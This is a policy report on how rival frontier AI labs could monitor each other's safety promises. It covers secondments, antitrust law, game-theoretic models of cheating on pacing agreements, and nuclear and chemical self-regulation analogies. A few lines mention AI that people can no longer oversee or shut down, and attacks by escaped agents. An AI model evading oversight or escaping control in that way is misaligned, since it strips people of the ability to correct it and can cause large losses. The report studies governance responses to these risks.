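OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* lists conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods among the protocols for its November assessors. A cooling-off period usually requires an evaluator to wait before joining or advising a competitor. Such a wait is difficult to impose in California, which voids most contracts that stop people from working for a competitor.

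Because a seconded engineer already works for a competitor, a cooling-off period would require the home lab to keep the engineer away from model development for a time after the posting. If a training secret loses half its value every four months, a six-month wait removes about 65% of the value and a year removes almost 90%. But with a six-month posting followed by a six-month wait, the home lab would lose a year of the engineer's normal work. Labs would be tempted to send people they could spare, and secondment would lose much of the skill that made it attractive. The host also couldn't see whether the engineer was staying away from model development, so it would need to monitor the home lab before it could trust the secondee.

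A neutral employer avoids part of this problem. Engineers would leave their labs for a fixed period, perhaps two years, and work for an independent body that paid them from a common fund and decided where to send them. Non-profits already do this on a small scale. Greenblatt, a Redwood employee, worked on the Hugging Face investigation under contract to METR. The engineers would bring a lab's skills without reporting to a lab, but they might still favour their old employer if they expected to return to it. The body could refuse to send anyone to a direct competitor of a recent employer, but with so few frontier labs, that rule might exclude most of its best people. It could also make more use of engineers who had left the industry for good.

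A lab could instead set up a small permanent team that inspects competitors and never works on the lab's own models. Nobody on the team would return to competing work, so a cooling-off period would matter only when someone left. The team's knowledge of model building would gradually become outdated, and new members would have to accept a serious limit on their careers. The host would also need proof that the team was not sharing what it saw with colleagues at the home lab. An outside auditor could hold the team's notes and pass only the findings to the home lab, but team members could still reveal information in private conversations.

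Of the three options, the neutral employer sacrifices the least skill for the protection it gives. But the labs would lose the direct view of a competitor that distinguishes secondment from embedded evaluation. That loss is probably acceptable for most promises, because a lab needs to know whether its rival kept its word and can find that out without sending its own employee.

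## Whether competition law allows these agreements

Mutual monitoring requires an agreement between competitors, and such agreements are suspect under competition law. In the United States, most kinds of monitoring are probably lawful if labs design them carefully. An agreement to slow AI development together is legally much riskier.

### What the Sherman Act forbids

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 bans every contract, combination or conspiracy "in restraint of trade", which courts take to mean only unreasonable restraints. Section 1 applies only to agreements, so a lab that decides alone to delay a model does not violate it.

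Agreements to fix prices, divide up customers or limit output are illegal per se, meaning that a court condemns them without considering the reasons for them. Courts judge most other agreements under the rule of reason, which weighs their benefits for competition against their harms. The law firm Holland & Knight thinks this classification would decide whether a pacing agreement is legal, because a safety justification is unlikely to save one that a court treats as a plain limit on output.

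Companies can also break the law by exchanging information, even if they never agree on what to do with it. In *United States v. Container Corporation* (1969), the Supreme Court ruled against makers of cardboard boxes who told each other, on request, the latest prices they had quoted to particular customers. They had not agreed to charge the same prices, but the exchange tended to keep prices steady. In *Todd v. Exxon* (2001), a federal appeals court allowed a lawsuit to proceed against oil companies that had exchanged detailed figures on staff pay. An exchange is legally riskier when the figures are recent, specific to one company and hidden from the public, and when only a few companies dominate the market.

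The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which both enforce competition law, once described a safe way to exchange price and pay data in health care. To qualify, a third party had to collect the data, the data had to be more than three months old, and each published statistic had to combine data from at least five companies, with none accounting for more than 25% of the statistic. The agencies withdrew that guidance in 2023, but it is still a useful benchmark. Frontier labs would struggle to meet it because they are few and differ greatly in size.

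### The law applied to each arrangement

**Testing.** When a lab red-teams a model its rival already sells, the results are mostly technical and of little use for fixing prices. Access before release is more sensitive, because the tester learns what the model can do and roughly when it will go on sale. A lab that knew its rival's next model was weak might postpone its own launch or keep its prices high. *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) suggests that fear of regulators may explain why the 2025 pilot covered only public models.

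The labs could keep testers apart from staff who set prices and launch dates, or have an intermediary run the tests and return only the safety results. Each lab should also remain free to release its own models, because an agreement to launch only with competitors' approval would give the labs a joint veto over each other's products. Common standards raise a milder version of this problem. AI Central's *The "Safety" Cartel* points out that a company that helps set a safety threshold can influence when a competitor's model reaches the market.

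**Incident sharing** is the easiest arrangement to defend. In 2014 the US Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission said that properly designed sharing of technical information about cyber threats was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* compares this with sharing information about model weaknesses, incident reports and defensive techniques. The legal risk comes mainly from details that rivals don't need. A lab that reports a faulty test environment helps others fix theirs, but if it adds that it has stopped training until March, it also tells them when to expect its next product. An intermediary could remove future plans, customers' names and costs from reports before passing them on.

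The labs should also consider that a developer who never receives the warnings could complain that the group is putting it at a disadvantage. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* notes that the Frontier Model Forum's members include neither start-ups nor Elon Musk's AI company.

Compute figures could help rivals coordinate both prices and output. If a lab learned that the chips its competitor uses to serve customers were 97% busy, it could raise its own prices, knowing that the competitor had little room for customers who left. Figures on research compute would show each lab how much research the others were doing, so they could all slow down without discussing it. Supporters of pacing might welcome that, but an antitrust lawyer would see it as a loss of competition.

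The usual safeguards, averaging and delay, make the figures less useful for monitoring. If three labs of equal size publish only their average research share, 50%, a lab whose own share is 40% can work out that the other two average 55%, but not which of them has broken a promise. A three-month delay is too long for checking a 60-day wait before using a new model in research, because the wait would be over before rivals saw the first day's figures.

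Dean and Larsen's auditor, who sees the details and reports only the result, would avoid this problem. A law could also require labs to publish figures, so that disclosure would not depend on an agreement between them. Rivals could still use the public figures to coordinate, so the law should require no more detail than the check needs.

An engineer seconded to a rival lab could see its prices, launch dates, salaries and hiring plans in a single week. Having a neutral body employ the engineer reduces the risk that this information reaches a competitor, as does limiting the reporting form to the promises under review.

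A promise not to recruit each other's staff creates a separate problem. In 2010 the Justice Department sued Adobe, Apple, Google, Intel, Intuit and Pixar over agreements not to approach each other's employees. Four of the companies later paid $415 million to settle a lawsuit by workers. Two labs would face less legal risk if their promise covered only the seconded engineers, during the posting and for a short time afterwards. They could then argue that the exchange would not work without the promise.

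### Why a slowdown is harder to defend

Labs that test each other's models or share information about incidents can still decide for themselves what to build and when to sell it. Felstead (2026) thinks most safety collaborations might survive a legal challenge, although much depends on the details, and that uncertainty alone deters companies from trying them. A joint pause is different because the labs give up some of that freedom. In *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, Felstead argues that a court could see a pause as an agreement among competitors to limit output and condemn it per se, without weighing its benefits.

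He illustrates this with a scheme proposed by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett. Developers test their models for dangerous capabilities, and one whose model fails stops work on it. Other developers are told and pause work on similar models until the problem has been investigated and brought under control. The legal risk depends on how firmly the labs commit themselves:

- If each lab decides for itself whether to pause, perhaps under public pressure, there is little legal risk.
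- If each lab signs a separate contract with a shared auditor, who runs the tests and triggers the pauses, the scheme is easier to defend than a direct agreement. One lab's failed test would still halt another lab's work, however.
- If the labs formally agree to pause together, they risk condemnation per se.

Felstead adds that the features that make a pause credible, such as firm commitments, verification and penalties, also help a plaintiff prove that an agreement existed. A compute accounting audit that is lawful by itself could therefore become part of an illegal agreement if its purpose is to enforce a joint cap on research. The 15% cap that Dean and Larsen propose would be much safer legally if a legislature imposed it, since labs that obey a law are not conspiring with each other.

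OpenAI's charter could raise a similar question. In it, OpenAI promises to stop competing with, and start assisting, a safety-conscious project that comes close to building artificial general intelligence before OpenAI does. Felstead argues that OpenAI could decide alone to stop competing, but would presumably need the other project's consent to assist it. That consent could turn the promise into an agreement to restrict output.

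A safety motive may not help the labs much in court. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an association of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that cheap engineering would endanger the public. The Supreme Court rejected the argument as an attack on the basic policy of the Sherman Act, which assumes that competition is good for the public. Felstead sees some merit in treating frontier AI differently, because a catastrophe would mostly harm people who had bought nothing from the labs. But a lab would have to risk years of litigation to find out whether a judge agreed.

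### Whether the labs need an exemption

OpenAI and Anthropic have given different answers. Altman said OpenAI didn't need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption before addressing safety, according to the Los Angeles Times. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's global policy chief, said the company needed no waiver to coordinate on safety with Anthropic and Google, and compared the work to cooperation between airlines, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google On AI Safety*. But Amodei wrote that some coordination that would help with pacing is "legally challenging" and needs government support. In a footnote quoted by Holland & Knight, he mentioned government mediation or antitrust waivers.

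Much of this disagreement arises because Lehane was talking about safety work and Amodei mostly about limits on pace, so both could be right. But The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* reports that Amodei also wants a narrow waiver for "certain kinds of safety conversations", and the two companies do seem to differ on that.

Antitrust officials have been sceptical. On 15 September Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, gave his personal opinion that everyone should be "deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for regulation and an antitrust exemption at the same time. Two days later Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's antitrust division, said the administration was considering whether to update the 2014 cybersecurity guidance to cover AI. He offered to meet any frontier lab with a concern but said none had asked, according to Perfil's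 *EE.UU. evalúa actualizar reglas antimonopolio ante los nuevos riesgos de la IA*. By 7 October, AI companies had approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption for a coordinated slowdown, as Koenig (2026) reports in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*.

Jonathan Kanter, who ran the antitrust division under President Biden, also sees no need for an exemption, because he thinks the law does not prohibit legitimate collaboration on safety. Most of the antitrust experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed an exemption too, but many wanted the agencies to issue guidance. One expert warned that industries have a long history of setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety.

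Chris Meserole, who runs the Frontier Model Forum, gave the strongest evidence that the law deters useful work. He testified that the Forum's members had been cautious even about discussing how to detect distillation, and that antitrust concerns had kept them from discussing how to counter it. The members would benefit from looser rules, and their lawyers may be more cautious than the law requires. Still, a company's lawyer can't safely rely on the opinion of a former official like Kanter, so clearer guidance would help even if he is right.

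### Federal guidance and existing protections

The DOJ and FTC issued general guidelines on collaboration between competitors in 2000 and withdrew them in December 2024. Mondaq's *DOJ And FTC Seek Public Input For Guidance On Business Collaborations* explains that the guidelines included a "safety zone" for collaborations whose participants together held no more than 20% of each affected market. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google together would almost certainly exceed that share of any market for frontier models.

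According to the Justice Department, the agencies asked the public in February 2026 what new guidelines should cover, with information sharing and collaborations on labor among the possible topics. They had not issued replacement guidelines by July, and the Chamber's experts were still asking for guidance in November. The Justice Department published a nine-page memo on AI on 3 December, but it concerns how companies control their own systems and comply with existing law (Smalley, 2026, *DOJ issues guidance on corporate use of AI*).

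Official encouragement does not give the labs immunity either. The six companies that signed the White House Accord promised to meet regularly to develop standards, but the Supreme Court held in *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940) that informal approval by officials does not excuse an illegal agreement.

A lab can ask the Justice Department for a business review letter on whether the department currently intends to challenge a particular plan. The FTC offers similar advisory opinions. Just Security objects that either can take months. That delay is a serious problem for engineers who need to warn a competitor about an attack today, but less so for a testing contract that already takes lawyers months. The greater weakness is that private plaintiffs and state attorneys general can still sue. A court may find the agencies' opinion persuasive but does not have to follow it.

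The National Cooperative Research and Production Act offers more protection. It requires courts to judge qualifying joint research under the rule of reason, and companies that notify the agencies face actual damages instead of the usual triple damages. Joint safety tests could qualify because, as Felstead notes, the law covers experiments, prototype testing and exchanges of research information. Just Security calls the notification process a poor fit for fast, informal exchanges, but a formal program of mutual testing could use it.

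The act excludes agreements that restrict output, so it would not protect a joint pause. Felstead suggests that Congress could add an exception for restrictions tied to a specific danger, such as a newly discovered capability, with a time limit and outside review.

### The bill in Congress

The U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), a bill introduced in July and sponsored by Senators Adam Schiff and Jim Banks, would go further. It would let companies exchange information and "assistance" to deal with risks such as biological weapons, theft of models, and AI that people can no longer oversee or shut down. Its definition of assistance includes personnel, so the bill might cover some secondments. Companies could also agree to delay or limit AI development if they first gave the Justice Department written notice. They would not need the department's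 approval, but it could ask a court to stop them.

A company that relied on the exemption would have to prove that it acted in good faith and that no more than an "insubstantial part" of its action had another purpose. That could be difficult for mutual monitoring, because a lab that checks whether its rival has slowed down wants to avoid falling behind as well as to prevent an accident. The exemption for sharing information also excludes price and cost information, so it might not cover compute figures detailed enough to reveal what a lab spends on serving customers.

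According to a Just Security article, these conditions make abuse highly unlikely, but its writers advised the sponsors on the bill. Google has endorsed the bill, according to the Office of Senator Jim Banks (2026).

In September an unnamed source told Bloomberg that the bill had become part of the annual defense bill, which Congress was still debating in early December. The bill was modeled on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which exempts sharing information about cyber threats from antitrust law but expires on 11 December 2026 unless Congress extends it. The House's version of the defense bill would keep that act in force through 2035, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*.

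### European competition law

An American exemption would not protect the labs in Europe, where they also sell their models. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union bans agreements and looser forms of coordination that restrict competition. It allows an exception if the agreement brings benefits that consumers share, the restriction is necessary to achieve them, and enough competition remains. The European Commission can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide turnover for violating the article.

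A case about car emissions suggests how the Commission might approach pacing. In 2021 it fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million because they had agreed with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust beyond what the law required. Daimler escaped a fine by reporting the agreement. The Commission accepted some of the companies' other technical cooperation, including work on common standards. Pacing differs in that AI labs would be holding back a technology that might endanger the public rather than protect it. But the case shows that the Commission will punish an agreement to limit technical development even when it does not fix prices.

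### Trade secrets and lawsuits

Even a lawful exchange can put a lab's trade secrets at risk. American law protects a trade secret only if its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. A lab can show a rival a training method under a confidentiality contract without losing that protection, but it might lose it by sharing the method carelessly.

The lab that receives the secret takes a risk too. If it later uses a similar method, it may have to prove that it developed that method independently. In 2018 Uber gave Waymo, Google's sister company, shares worth about $245 million to settle a claim that a former Google engineer had taken secrets about self-driving cars. An intermediary would protect both sides, because the rival would never see the method. If a rival's staff must see the method, the labs should record who saw what and keep those people away from similar work.

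Shared records can also become evidence in court, as OpenAI's reports to California did. If a lab sends an incident report to five competitors, a plaintiff can demand it from any of the six companies. A lab that includes its lawyers' advice may lose the right to keep that advice confidential, although courts make some exceptions for companies with a common legal interest. The Schiff–Banks bill would keep notices to the Justice Department from the public, but not the labs' ordinary reports to each other.

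Deleting the records is not a safe alternative, because a company that reasonably expects a lawsuit must keep the relevant evidence even if its contract with a rival requires destroying it. This already affects OpenAI and Anthropic, because the FTC has demanded their records. The agency is also likely to compel executives to testify, according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026). Before sharing anything, labs should agree how long to keep each kind of record and who can suspend deletion when a lawsuit becomes likely.

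## Whether rivals would keep an agreement and act on a breach

Even a lawful agreement will fail if the labs expect to gain by breaking it. At Davos in January 2026, Demis Hassabis said he thought he would support a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. Dario Amodei said he would also prefer that, but that an enforceable agreement was very hard to achieve. *Racing to Ruin*, by the economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026), starts from this exchange and examines why coordination is so hard.

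The prisoner's dilemma is the usual model for whether rivals would keep an agreement, and Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* described the labs' position that way in July. Players in that game have a strong incentive to cheat if they meet only once, but labs that deal with each other month after month have more to lose by cheating.

### When cheating pays

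In a simple model, two labs decide each month whether to keep to an agreed limit. If both keep to it, each earns 3. If only one breaks it, that lab earns 5 and the other earns 0. If both break it, each earns 1. In a single month, a lab earns more by breaking the limit whatever its rival does, because 5 is more than 3 and 1 is more than 0. Both labs therefore break it and earn 1 each, although they would have earned 3 each if both had kept to it.

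Suppose now that the game continues, that monitoring catches a cheat with probability *p* each month, and that both labs race permanently once a cheat is caught. Let *δ* be the weight a lab gives to next month's earnings compared with this month's. At *δ* = 0.9, a payment of 10 next month is worth 9 now.

A month of cheating gains a lab 5 − 3 = 2. If the monitor catches it, the lab earns 1 instead of 3 in every later month. That loss is worth

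2*δ* + 2*δ*<sup>2</sup> + 2*δ*<sup>3</sup> + … = 2*δ*/(1 − *δ*)

today. The lab has reason to hold back if the expected loss is at least as large as the gain:

*p* × 2*δ*/(1 − *δ*) ≥ 2, which gives *p* ≥ (1 − *δ*)/*δ*.

A lab that planned to go on cheating until someone noticed would face the same choice every month, so the condition would not change.

At *δ* = 0.9, the monitor needs about an 11% chance of catching a cheat each month. At 0.6 it needs about 67%. At 0.5 it must catch every cheat, and below 0.5 even perfect monitoring fails to deter cheating, because the lab cares too little about what it would lose.

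A lab's *δ* can be low because the race may end soon, even if its managers are patient. If the race has a one in ten chance of ending each month, a perfectly patient lab should use a *δ* of 0.9, and the race lasts ten months on average. At 0.6 it lasts two and a half months, and at 0.5 it lasts two. A lab that expects its next model to settle the contest has little reason to fear retaliation afterwards. A decisive race can also make cheating more tempting. If the payoff from racing alone is 11 instead of 5, a lab gains 8 instead of 2 by cheating, and the required chance of detection at *δ* = 0.9 rises from 11% to 44%.

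Frequent checks partly make up for this. In a race that lasts two years on average, each monthly check needs about a 4% chance of detecting cheating to deter it, and each half-yearly check needs 33%. An auditor with a 10% chance of exposing a hidden computing job each fortnight could deter cheating in this game if the labs expected the race to last at least five months.

The payoffs are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones. But the formula shows that two people can agree on how good the monitoring is and still disagree about whether it would work, if only one of them expects the race to end soon.

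### False alarms, forgiveness and more than two labs

The monitor may also accuse labs that have kept their word. If it does so with probability *q* each month, the condition becomes

*p* ≥ (1 − *δ*)/*δ* + 2*q*.

False alarms weaken deterrence in two ways. An honest lab already runs a risk *q* of losing the agreement, so only the additional risk from cheating deters it. The agreement is also worth less to a lab if it is likely to end by mistake. At *δ* = 0.9, a 5% monthly rate of false alarms raises the chance of detection needed to deter cheating from 11% to 21%. At that rate, the agreement has only a 60% chance of surviving ten months even if both labs stay honest.

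The labs could punish a breach less severely, for example by racing for five months and then returning to the limit. Ignoring false alarms, this would require a 27% chance of detection instead of 11%, but a false alarm would no longer end the agreement. However, each lab would keep the models it trained and the methods it discovered during those five months, so the old limit may no longer make sense.

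Another weakness of permanent retaliation is that, after a breach, both labs would still earn more by cooperating again (3 each) than by racing (1 each). The lab that cheated can apologise and propose a fresh start, and the victim has good reason to accept. If labs expect that, the threat deters them less. A third party's penalty is more believable, since the victim doesn't have to hurt itself to carry it out.

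False alarms become more likely as more labs join. If six labs each face a 1% chance of a wrongful accusation every month, there is almost a 6% chance that at least one will be wrongly accused that month. If a lab retaliates by racing, it also punishes the four or five labs that did nothing wrong. A lab that never joined can race without breaking any promise, which is why Meta's doubts about joint standards matter to the others.

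An agreement need not fail just because many labs are involved. Fudenberg and Koh argue that their result for two firms extends to any number if every firm can see immediately when another stops. Each firm that stops knows the remaining ones will notice, until a single firm is left with no reason to continue. The argument also assumes that every firm finds further development too dangerous to be worthwhile.

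### How information can make a race more dangerous

Better monitoring always helps in the repeated game, but an older model, from *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), leads to nearly the opposite conclusion. In that model, several teams compete once to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and a maximum *μ*, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's AI works safely with a probability equal to the team's chosen safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster.

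Another number, enmity, measures how much each team minds losing, from 0 (it doesn't care who succeeds) to 1 (a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster).

When all teams know each other's capabilities, the leader's safety level equals its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1. With an enmity of 1 and a lead of 0.3, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.3 and accepts a 70% chance of disaster. It cuts precautions because the team just behind could otherwise overtake it by cutting its own. A team that doesn't know how close the race is lacks such a precise reason to take that risk.

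The formulas that Armstrong and colleagues derive give these chances of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity | Maximum capability *μ* | Teams know nobody's capability | Each knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

Ignorance is never worse than knowledge in this model, but the last row shows that public knowledge can be safer than private knowledge when enmity is low and skill matters little compared with taking risks. A real lab could hardly choose complete ignorance, since it knows a good deal about its own models and can buy access to its rivals'.

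The model also leaves out what a monitoring agreement would add, since its teams compete only once, can't see each other's precautions, and can't punish anyone. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that teams could agree to avoid a race to the bottom, and warn that secrecy may hinder such agreements. Their result therefore supports caution about what labs reveal, but it isn't a general argument against monitoring.

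### Trust and the speed of news

The two 2026 models by Fudenberg and Koh add time, so a firm can respond to what it learns. In *Racing to Ruin*, two firms develop a technology that could destroy the whole industry, and each can stop for good. The danger ends only when both have stopped. If each firm immediately sees that the other has stopped, both stop by a definite point, even though they compete. If each finds out slowly enough, racing forever can also be an equilibrium, meaning that neither firm gains by changing course alone. A firm that stopped first would fall behind while still facing the danger from its rival's work.

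Fudenberg and Koh then let each firm suspect that its rival might never stop under any circumstances. If trust is low enough, neither stops and disaster is certain. At intermediate levels of trust, firms may stop together immediately or race forever. With more trust, stopping first becomes worthwhile.

Here, faster news makes stopping first safer, because a willing rival will follow sooner, but it also makes it less dangerous to keep racing until the rival has definitely stopped. In one numerical example, each firm thinks there is only about an 8% chance that the other is willing to stop, and the race leads to disaster after a year on average. If news takes more than about 2.3 years to arrive, the firms can still stop together, because waiting for proof is too dangerous. If it takes between about seven months and 2.3 years, each firm prefers to wait for proof, so both race to disaster. If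 it takes less than about seven months, stopping first is the better choice. An 8% chance is enough to make stopping worthwhile only because the assumed danger is so extreme.

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, concludes from this work that slowing AI would need both information sharing and tools to verify it. The example also suggests that a modest improvement in monitoring could do harm. Clark quotes the finding in *Import AI 468* but does not say how labs should respond to it. Labs could agree on a date for everyone to stop and have evaluators in place to confirm it that day, so that no lab gains much by waiting to see what the others do.

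*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) presents a later model that is closer to pacing. Firms can speed up, slow down or resume at any time, while safety research advances steadily. Disaster becomes possible only when the leading firm's technology gets ahead of safety. If the risk is low, firms race. If it is moderate, they may either race or keep pace with safety research, depending on what each expects of the other. If it is high, both firms racing is no longer an equilibrium, because the leader gains by slowing down even if its rival won't. Firms then can't credibly threaten to race for good, but they no longer need that threat.

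Hidden work makes the moderate case harder. Suppose a lab uses its best model internally for six months before releasing it, and safety research advances half as fast as a lab could develop new capabilities. A lab that cheated could build a lead equal to three months of full-speed work before its rival noticed. If the delay is long enough, that lead outweighs anything the rival can do in response. Fudenberg and Koh conclude that an embedded evaluator who follows internal models could make pacing easier to sustain. The testing contract that OpenAI and Anthropic drafted would not have helped, because it covered only models already on sale.

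All this assumes that the labs agree about the risk. If one lab thinks disaster is likely and another thinks it is unlikely, the first may want to slow down while the second still has a strong incentive to race.

### Showing safety practice without showing progress

The older and newer models disagree less when information about what a rival can build is separated from information about how carefully it works. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams learn only about capabilities, and the leader uses this to judge how careful it can be without losing its lead. If a lab learned instead that its rival had kept its monitoring on and finished its tests before release, it would have less reason to fear that caution would put it behind.

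The four monitoring arrangements reveal these two kinds of information in different proportions. An incident report is mostly about safety practice. Red-teaming shows both how well a model behaves and how much it can do. Detailed compute figures mostly show how fast a lab could be moving, and a seconded engineer may see everything.

Monitoring an agreement on pace has to reveal something about progress, but an auditor could report only whether each lab was below the limit. A lab would then know that its rival had kept the agreement, but not that the rival was two weeks from overtaking it. Little is lost in the repeated game, because a lab needs to know only whether a breach has occurred. Limiting the report also avoids a problem in Armstrong and colleagues' model, where the leader cuts its precautions when it sees that a rival is close.

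### Peer review in the nuclear industry

American nuclear utilities set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, after the accident at Three Mile Island. Its plant inspection teams include experienced operators on loan from other utilities. INPO gives each plant a confidential rating, which it has shown to the chief executives of other utilities in private meetings. Keeping the inspection reports confidential prevents people who live near a plant from reading them, but it lets the plant's managers speak more frankly than they would in public.

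Every US utility with a nuclear plant belongs to INPO. GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (1991) noted that INPO has no legal authority over utilities, and the industry meant it to supplement the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). Even so, Camacho's *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (2026) reports that the NRC's chair, Ho Nieh, says INPO's reviews are far more intrusive than anything the NRC does.

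Utilities accept this partly because an accident at one plant hurts all of them. According to NRC's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report*, the industry gave INPO the authority to press members to change because it recognised that each utility's actions affect all the others. The Price-Anderson Act also requires reactor operators to help pay for a serious accident at another company's plant. The commentator Devanney writes that insurance would be nearly impossible to get for a plant outside INPO, and Camacho reports that insurers use INPO's practices when they set premiums.

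As a last resort, INPO can take its assessment of a plant to the NRC. According to King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, it has done so twice, and in one of those cases the NRC ordered a shutdown. Even though INPO has rarely done this, a manager who knows that a bad review could close the plant has good reason to act on it.

Safe operation also turned out to be profitable. A 1998 study at MIT estimated that INPO's work led to fewer unexpected shutdowns and more time at full power, and an INPO executive told Camacho that recovering from even a simple emergency shutdown costs about $10 million. But researchers can't easily tell how much of the industry's improvement INPO caused, because all the utilities joined at about the same time, leaving no outsiders for comparison, and government regulation became stricter in the same period.

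The system may now be weakening. Only one of nine companies in a federal programme for new reactor designs has joined INPO's programme for reactor suppliers. Some start-ups say it is too early to commit, and an industry consultant told Camacho that newcomers tend to see INPO as more red tape. Meanwhile, the NRC plans to inspect plants less often, which Nieh justifies by citing the industry's own strong safety culture. If the NRC relies more on INPO while new companies stay out of it, both the regulator and INPO could become less effective.

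### Self-assessment in the chemical industry

Responsible Care, the chemical industry's programme, began with a similar problem and had much weaker controls. Nash found that environmental codes of this kind arise in industries that the public considers unsafe, untrustworthy or lacking in self-control. Public opinion of American chemical companies kept falling after an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984. The share of Americans with a favourable view of the industry fell from 30% to 14% during the 1980s. In 1989 the industry's main trade association created Responsible Care and made it a condition of membership.

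The programme's six codes contained more than 100 management practices, but they specified procedures rather than results. A company could meet a requirement to reduce waste by redesigning its production process or by using less office paper. Each company assessed itself once a year, and its chief executive signed the result, which no outsider had to check. The association could expel a persistent offender, but had not expelled anyone by the time King and Lenox wrote.

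King and Lenox used a public register of toxic emissions from 1987 to 1996 to test whether the programme worked. The data covered 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 firms, of which 130 were members in 1990 and 160 by 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity, then compared each facility's emissions with the amount they would expect from a facility of its size and type.

Firms that polluted more than their peers were more likely to be members, perhaps because they had more to gain from the programme's reputation. King and Lenox compared how quickly members and non-members improved, and found no evidence that membership helped. In one of their two analyses, members improved more slowly. They concluded that an industry has difficulty regulating itself without explicit penalties.

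Their study had a serious weakness because companies chose whether to join. A firm that found pollution hard to reduce might have joined to get help, and its slow progress would be weak evidence about the programme's effect. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger tried to correct for this in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, using data on 2,735 plants from 1988 to 2001. For each plant, they used the circumstances of the company's other plants to predict whether the company would join. For instance, strict local rules that forced a company to clean up a plant in New Jersey would make joining cheaper for the company, but would not directly change pollution at its plant in Louisiana.

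A second study also found no reduction. In several versions of the analysis, members' toxic air pollution per employee rose by 7–9% compared with similar non-members, about as much as the industry normally cuts in a year. The study's correction depends on assumptions, including that improvements at one plant don't make it much cheaper to clean up another. But because the study used a different method and better data, it strengthens the case that the original programme did little.

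By 2002 the association had replaced the codes with a new management system and added a mandatory security programme with outside verification, according to Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). King later advised, in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, that successful programmes have clear and impartial checks, pressure from a government or campaign groups, and a way to revise their rules.

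### Which conditions AI labs share

| | Nuclear utilities in INPO | Chemical firms in Responsible Care before 2002 | Frontier AI labs in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition between members | Little at first, because most utilities served their own areas | Strong in many products | Strong, for customers, staff and investors |
| Inspection | Teams that include other utilities' staff | Self-assessment | Each signatory of the White House Accord will hire its own auditor |
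| Shared cost of an accident | Public distrust and a share of large claims | Public distrust | Public distrust, but a rival may also gain customers |
| Insurance | Strongly favours members | No similar pressure through the programme | No similar pressure |
| Government threat | A regulator can close a plant | Regulators enforce pollution law but not the codes | State lawsuits and federal investigations, but no agency with a specific legal power to stop frontier training |

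The nuclear industry was helped most by the fact that an accident at one company hurt the others, and this is only partly true of AI labs. A serious accident at one lab would probably lead to stricter rules for all of them. But the Hugging Face attack gave OpenAI's competitors a chance to present themselves as safer, and California sued only OpenAI. When INPO began, a utility's customers could not usually switch to a neighbouring company after an accident, so a visiting engineer had few commercial secrets to take home. Labs that sell to the same customers have much more reason to keep each other's staff out.

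The labs' checks on themselves are closer to Responsible Care than to the nuclear model, although the Accord at least requires outsiders to examine their controls. The labs could move towards the nuclear model without waiting for a new law by having one inspection body use the same method at every lab. They could also buy joint insurance that raised every member's premium after a serious accident and charged the highest premiums to labs with poor inspection results. That would give each lab a financial reason to care about its rivals' safety. The scheme could cover attacks by escaped agents and other large but limited losses. A catastrophe would be hard to insure this way because the insurer might not survive it.

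### Coordinated pausing

INPO concentrates on preventing accidents, while some AI agreements would also cover what labs should do when they discover a new danger. *Coordinated pausing* (Alaga and Schuett, 2023) sets out the most detailed scheme of this kind, which Felstead used to illustrate the legal risks. If one lab's model fails a test for a dangerous capability, such as helping to make biological weapons, every developer pauses work on similar models, stops deploying them and stops publishing related research. The developer of the failed model also isolates it. Developers resume only after reaching agreed safety thresholds, which may be stricter than those that triggered the pause.

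Alaga and Schuett describe four versions, which differ mainly in who holds the power:

| Version | Who checks that labs pause | What happens if one does not | Who decides when to resume |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary | The public and whistleblowers | Bad publicity | Each lab for itself |
| Agreement between labs | The other labs | Contractual penalties | The labs together |
| Shared auditor | The auditor | Whatever the auditor's contracts provide | The auditor |
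| Legal requirement | A regulator | Fines | The regulator, on the auditor's advice |

They also suggest that the Frontier Model Forum could make pausing a condition of membership. Members would have to report a failed test to the Forum and pause when it told them of one, but the Forum would not run the tests itself. They think a shared auditor best balances usefulness with what labs might accept, though they wrote in 2023, when they knew of only one organisation that could do the job. A shared auditor is also legally safer than a direct agreement to pause.

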